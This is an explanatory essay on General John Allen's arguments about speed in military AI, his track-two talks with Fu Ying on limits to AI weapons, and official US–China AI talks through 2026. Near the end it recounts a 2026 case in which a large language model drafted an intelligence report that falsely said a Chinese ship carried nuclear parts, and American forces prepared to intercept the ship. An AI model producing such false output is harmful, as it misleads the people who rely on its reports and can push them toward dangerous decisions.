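Allen discussed speed again at a session for the US Defense Department on 16 December 2021. According to the organisers' summary of the talk he gave with Husain, he argued that the United States should adopt these technologies early and make moving quickly through the OODA loop central to its strategy. Opponents would then have to shrink their own loops to nothing and would suffer a moral collapse, presumably losing the will to fight. If the United States lagged, it would decide and adapt more slowly, be easier to surprise and be less accurate.

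Faster decisions are not necessarily more accurate. James Johnson (2022) makes roughly this objection in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, arguing that people who cite Boyd for speed have missed the most important part of the loop, orientation. For Boyd, this was the picture of the world that a commander builds from culture, experience and new information. It shapes what he notices as well as what he decides, so if it is wrong, going through the loop faster only makes his mistakes happen sooner. Machine-learning software has only the patterns in its training data. Those are good enough for logistics or satellite navigation, where conditions mostly stay the same, but not for fighting an enemy who tries hard to change conditions. The problem is worst in a nuclear crisis, because there is almost no real data and developers would have to train the system on simulations.

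James Johnson also doubts that keeping a person in the loop solves the problem. People under stress and short of time tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, which is known as automation bias. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target is formally in the loop but has too little time to assess the recommendation. West and Allen thought the human's position would decide the contest, but it may matter less than how much time and information that person has.

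In his view, neither American nor Chinese thinking dealt with what happens when fast decisions on the battlefield have consequences for the whole war. Writers in PLA Daily had predicted in 2022 that AI would automate the OODA loop for commanding autonomous weapons, though they also stressed training and how people and machines work together. A Pentagon plan from the same year proposed using AI to speed up decisions across all the services. If he was right, the two militaries were closer in outlook than Allen supposed.

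This critique is more convincing about a general's decisions than about a sailor's when a missile is seconds from the ship. White (2026), of the US Army War College, notes that air defences such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome already predict where an incoming threat will be and fire at it automatically. In Ukraine, some small attack drones complete the final approach on their own when the enemy jams their signal. In such cases, people make their decision earlier, when they set the conditions under which the machine may fire. Allen's argument is strong here, because a navy that insisted on approving each shot would lose ships.

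Automated systems make mistakes even in these narrow tasks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. White worries about larger failures, in which an enemy feeds false signals to an automated force or two automated forces trigger each other. He compares this to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another cut the value of shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes.

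The air-defence systems also weaken the contrast West and Allen drew. The United States had taken people out of some firing decisions by 1980, when Phalanx entered service, nearly four decades before they described the country as mired in debate. Any handicap from American hesitation would be in attack, where the machine has to distinguish soldiers from civilians and a mistake can start or widen a war.

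### The surveillance warning

The 2018 *Proceedings* article also applied the idea of an automated loop to Chinese society. Allen and Husain wrote that China had launched a system of "social credits" that year to judge its citizens' loyalty. It would reportedly combine every person's online activity, shopping, legal records and attendance at protests into a score, and people with low scores would automatically lose access to loans or flights. Allen and Husain wondered whether the lowest scores might lead to prison.

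Later research found no such nationwide score. China's social credit project goes back to a 2014 government plan, and in practice it has been fragmented, not very digital and aimed mainly at businesses. Some cities tested scores for residents, with small rewards and penalties. The travel bans were real, but most came from a court blacklist of people who had failed to pay what a judge ordered. A court decided who went on the list, not an algorithm rating people's loyalty. Allen and Husain repeated what much of the Western press believed at the time, and they qualified the claim with "reportedly".

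The evidence for police surveillance is much better. Four months earlier, West and Allen had reported that Chinese police were combining video, social media activity, online purchases, travel records and identity data in a "police cloud" under a programme called Sharp Eyes. The harshest known case is in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, where police have used such data to choose people to investigate and have sent some of them to detention camps.

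## Why did Allen also seek agreements with China on military AI?

Allen wanted the United States to win its competition with China, but he feared that the competition could lead to a war neither country wanted. Between October 2019 and October 2020, while he was president of Brookings, he helped lead three meetings at which American and Chinese experts discussed limits on military AI.

The meetings were a *track-two dialogue*, or unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different countries. Participants cannot sign anything for their governments, but they can try out ideas that a serving official would find risky to raise and learn how the other side thinks. Such talks are most useful when governments have stopped speaking to each other. Allen wrote in 2020 that direct communication between Washington and Beijing had broken down on a range of issues.

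Allen described the relationship as a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. For example, the US Navy might buy attack drones to help defend Taiwan. Chinese planners would see that the drones could also attack China and buy more of their own, which the Americans would take as proof that they were right to worry. Both sides would have spent more without becoming safer.

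Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, explained why AI makes this worse. A strategist doesn't know how a rival will use AI in battle, and nobody knows how powerful the technology will become, so it is rational to prepare for something bad. Meserole, who worked at Brookings under Allen, thought the two countries were too suspicious of each other to cooperate fully but relied too much on each other's supply chains to compete fully. Meserole's "least worst option" was to restrict trade in some AI hardware and software while sharing information about it.

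### The meetings with Fu Ying

Allen's Chinese counterpart was Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Her centre organised the talks with Brookings, the Berggruen Institute (which publishes *Noema*) and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. The three one-day meetings took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online in October 2020. The participants kept the discussions confidential until Fu and Allen published their essays that December.

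They discussed four subjects:

- **Targets:** whether AI weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and whether there should be "AI-free zones".
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how to prevent unintended escalation by keeping force proportionate and people involved.
- **Data:** what data developers may use to train AI weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data.
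- **International norms:** what part the two countries should play in setting rules for everyone.

The question about corrupting data was the most original. Both countries have a selfish reason not to sabotage the part of the other's targeting software that distinguishes hospitals from barracks. If the software misidentifies a hospital as a barracks, a missile may well hit a hospital on the saboteur's side, even though such sabotage is an obvious thing to try in a war.

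Both teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attacking military targets, not civilians) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain), and that developers as well as operators should be responsible for this. They also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking.

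These results are modest, because the law on distinction and proportionality already bound both countries, and "appropriate" could describe an officer who approves every shot or one who watches a screen while the machine fires. The Chinese side proposed a scale of weapon autonomy that might have made the second point more precise. Its five grades were semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated, labels that resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. Negotiators could use such a scale to set limits, for example by agreeing that no weapon above the third grade may attack people. Fu did not define the grades or report how the Americans responded.

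Her essay also shows how far both sides were from campaigners who want to ban such weapons. She thought a global consensus on a total ban would be hard to reach and that the militarisation of AI was "all but inevitable". But she wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that take no account of responsibility or risk. It is unclear whether the Americans agreed, and Allen's list of shared points contains no prohibition.

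Allen cautioned that the points reflected the experts' views and "not necessarily their respective governments". Fu came closer to speaking for her government when she wrote that China "is ready to work with the U.S." on governing AI. As a former vice minister, she probably knows Beijing's thinking better than most professors do, but her statement was not a commitment by the Chinese government.

### Are limits easier to agree early?

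In his half of the *Noema* piece, Allen argued for seeking agreements soon. Most AI weapons were still immature in 2020 and few were in wide use. Armed forces will be much less willing to give up a system once they have paid for it and built their plans around it. He contrasted AI weapons with cybersecurity, where serious debate began only after countries had built a global network and attackers had exploited it. He wrote that the security dilemma might close the "window of opportunity" if the two governments waited, but that "a runaway arms race is not inevitable".

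The history of arms control gives this argument mixed support. Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there, and blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. But the European powers promised in 1899 not to fire poison-gas shells, and they used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The main limits on nuclear missiles and landmines came after countries had deployed them in great numbers. Countries have little invested in a weapon early on, but they also don't know what they would give up by limiting it, which can make generals reluctant to promise anything.

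If Allen was right about timing, agreement has since become harder. In *U.S. General*, an interview with Ukrinform, he praised Ukraine's use of AI to direct precise fire and said the theory of hyperwar was becoming reality.

Checking compliance is a bigger problem. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) similarly noted that AI, unlike most weapons, is intangible. It recommended *confidence-building measures*, which CNAS (2021) had also proposed for military AI. These are steps states take, alone or together, to make misunderstandings less likely, such as explaining how they test their weapons.

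The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, argued that Beijing would cheat on an agreement. It said American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It compared this to Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control.

The Soviet record suggests that an agreement with a distrusted rival can work if each side can see what the other is doing. Moscow signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and ran a vast secret programme anyway. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, but after the inspections had ended. A limit on how much autonomy a weapon has looks more like the biological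 convention, so there is strong reason to expect little from it. An agreement to warn each other about accidents needs much less trust.

### From "AI alarmists" to treaties

Allen sounded quite different in 2017. In the space-race article, as reprinted by Gulf News, he and Husain wrote that Americans "must resist AI alarmists like Elon Musk". They accused Musk of irresponsibly describing AI as an effort to "summon the demon" and blaming it for a coming world war. They also asked Washington to keep competitiveness in mind "as the clamour for curbs on AI grows".

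They were not quite fair to Musk, who had warned that September that competition between countries for AI superiority could cause a third world war. Three years later Allen raised a very similar worry, warning of the kind of brinkmanship that had led the United States and the Soviet Union to build "potentially catastrophic" nuclear stockpiles.

The change was already visible in October 2019, the month of the Beijing meeting. *Avoiding dangers of AI in warfare requires responsible U.S. leadership*, Princeton University's account of a public talk, quotes Allen as saying it was "way too easy to kill people in the battle space", by which he meant above all innocent people. No autonomous system was close to being able to judge whether an attack was necessary, whom it would hit and how much force to use. He was open to a treaty that banned the technology entirely or allowed it only for certain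 purposes. He also praised Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm.

Allen set out what a treaty might contain in a 2021 Brookings commentary with West, *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*. They proposed six principles:

1. Build human rights, accountability and the protection of civilians into military decisions that use AI.
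2. Have people make the final decisions on missile launches, drone attacks and large-scale military actions.
3. Keep AI algorithms out of nuclear command and control.
4. Do not steal vital commercial data or, unprovoked, disrupt power grids, financial networks or hospitals by digital means.
5. Share more information about how countries test AI weapons.
6. Check compliance through expert meetings, exchanges of information and periodic site inspections.

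They offered the post-war treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedents, and repeated that agreement would be much easier before armed forces had fully fielded AI. Most of those precedents count against this claim, since countries had already used or stockpiled the weapons by the time they agreed to the treaties. The two men also did not explain how an inspector would find an algorithm.

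Allen seems to have changed his mind about the danger but not about the need to compete. The treaty commentary begins with a warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that America was investing too little, and ends by endorsing the commission's call for action. West and Allen also insisted that China and Russia take part, because otherwise democracies would be "self-constrained" while their adversaries were not. That December, Allen again told a Defense Department audience that the United States should adopt AI early and move fast.

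A government can build weapons while negotiating limits on them, as the United States did with missiles throughout the Cold War, and a general of Allen's age would not find that odd. But his two positions do conflict, because requiring a person to approve every drone attack makes the attack slower, and in December 2021 Allen wanted to win by being faster. West and Allen did not say how much speed they would give up for human approval. Allen's choice of partners may explain some of the difference in emphasis. He generally called for speed alongside Husain, who sold AI, and for restraint alongside Fu or West.

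### Does racing make weapons less safe?

Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, thought that talk of a race was itself dangerous. He argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that the real danger was that the perception of a race would make every country rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that one of them would fall behind.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thought "security dilemma" described the competition better than "arms race." Scholars usually reserve "arms race" for abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10 percent a year on one definition. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre saw two ways a security dilemma could leave both countries worse off.

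The first risk is that each side automates more of its forces to keep up with the other, until leaders can no longer control or end a war. Scharre cited Allen and Husain's term "hyperwar" as an American name for this. He noted that financial regulators can halt trading when automated programs cause a market crash, but nobody can halt two armies that way. The second risk is that each side cuts back on testing. Scharre's example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemen.

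The Osprey had no close foreign competitor, so it is direct evidence that deadlines can kill, but only indirect evidence that rivalry can. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a mathematical model of technology races between states. In the model, a country that is far behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a country only slightly behind a bitter rival will cut corners to try to get ahead. The model is theoretical, but it fits the present situation uncomfortably well, since the best public Chinese models are months behind the American ones. It also gives Allen a partial defence, because a long American lead might be safer than a short one.

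The usual reply to Scharre is that restraint by one side alone is risky. Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if badly. Pete Hegseth, defence secretary in Trump's second term, gave an answer when he ordered the military to adopt more AI. He said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" between people and machines, according to the online magazine Lawfare.

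But Scharre wrote that the United States should keep adopting AI and that there was no guarantee China or Russia would cooperate in good faith, so he was not asking for one-sided restraint. His main recommendation was better testing, which is worth having whatever China does, because a weapon that fails or hits the wrong target is no advantage. Allen and Fu's group had also asked for more testing in 2020. Scharre wanted officials to stop talking about an arms race, and of his criticisms this one applies most strongly to Allen, who used that sort of language.

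An incident in spring 2026 shows that military AI can be dangerous even without autonomous weapons. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle's title overstates the evidence, since an interception need not have led to war. Still, the incident came close to what Fu had warned of in 2020, that wrong information from AI could lead commanders to misjudge a situation and move their forces, and it did so with people in charge throughout.

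### Allen's statements since 2022

Few of the easily found public statements Allen has made since leaving Brookings discuss agreements with China. They are mostly about allies, Ukraine and chips. He may have argued for such agreements in private, or in interviews that attracted little notice.

In December 2024 the technology centre he leads held a dinner in Washington about the incoming Trump administration. The notes, published by GLOBSEC (2024), call for the United States to keep its technological edge and form a formal alliance on AI and quantum computing with the EU, Japan and South Korea. They also propose that democracies develop safety and ethics standards together. They do not mention talks with Beijing or attribute any view to Allen.

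Allen co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article with Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry. According to GLOBSEC's *Europe's chip strategy needs a rethink*, they want Europe to cooperate more closely with the United States and protect its chip industry from Chinese subsidies. Allen may have an interest in this, because he sits on the board of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, according to *Gen. John R. Allen, USMC (Ret.)*, a biography from Electra, an aircraft company he advises. In Summation's podcast *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan's future*, he discussed whether having a generation of soldiers who are only children might deter China from invading Taiwan.

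Fu has become less hopeful. China-US Focus reported her saying later that few people saw much promise in US–China cooperation on AI because political tension was overshadowing scientific work. Unofficial talks have still continued. Tsinghua CISS, the centre she chaired during the talks with Allen, describes several in recent years and considers them useful for reducing misunderstanding.

### Official talks

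The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than West and Allen's third principle. It leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in nuclear command, for example to detect an incoming attack, and includes no way to verify compliance.

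After Trump met Xi in Beijing in 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the governments to exchange technical methods and avoid anything like an arms-control treaty. They wanted the talks to cover shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls. Drawing on the Geneva talks, they also urged each country to send both senior officials and technical experts.

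The subject next came up in September during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic language. Later that month the two sides agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold another round of talks in November, and open a communication channel for AI, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

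There is no known link between these agreements and the talks Allen led. Some of the ideas overlap, but other people were proposing them too. Before the Beijing summit, Hass and Chan had suggested an emergency hotline in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, and Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt had attended a meeting on AI safety in Beijing in 2019.

The new channel also falls short of the limits on weapons that Allen and Fu discussed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its AI models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
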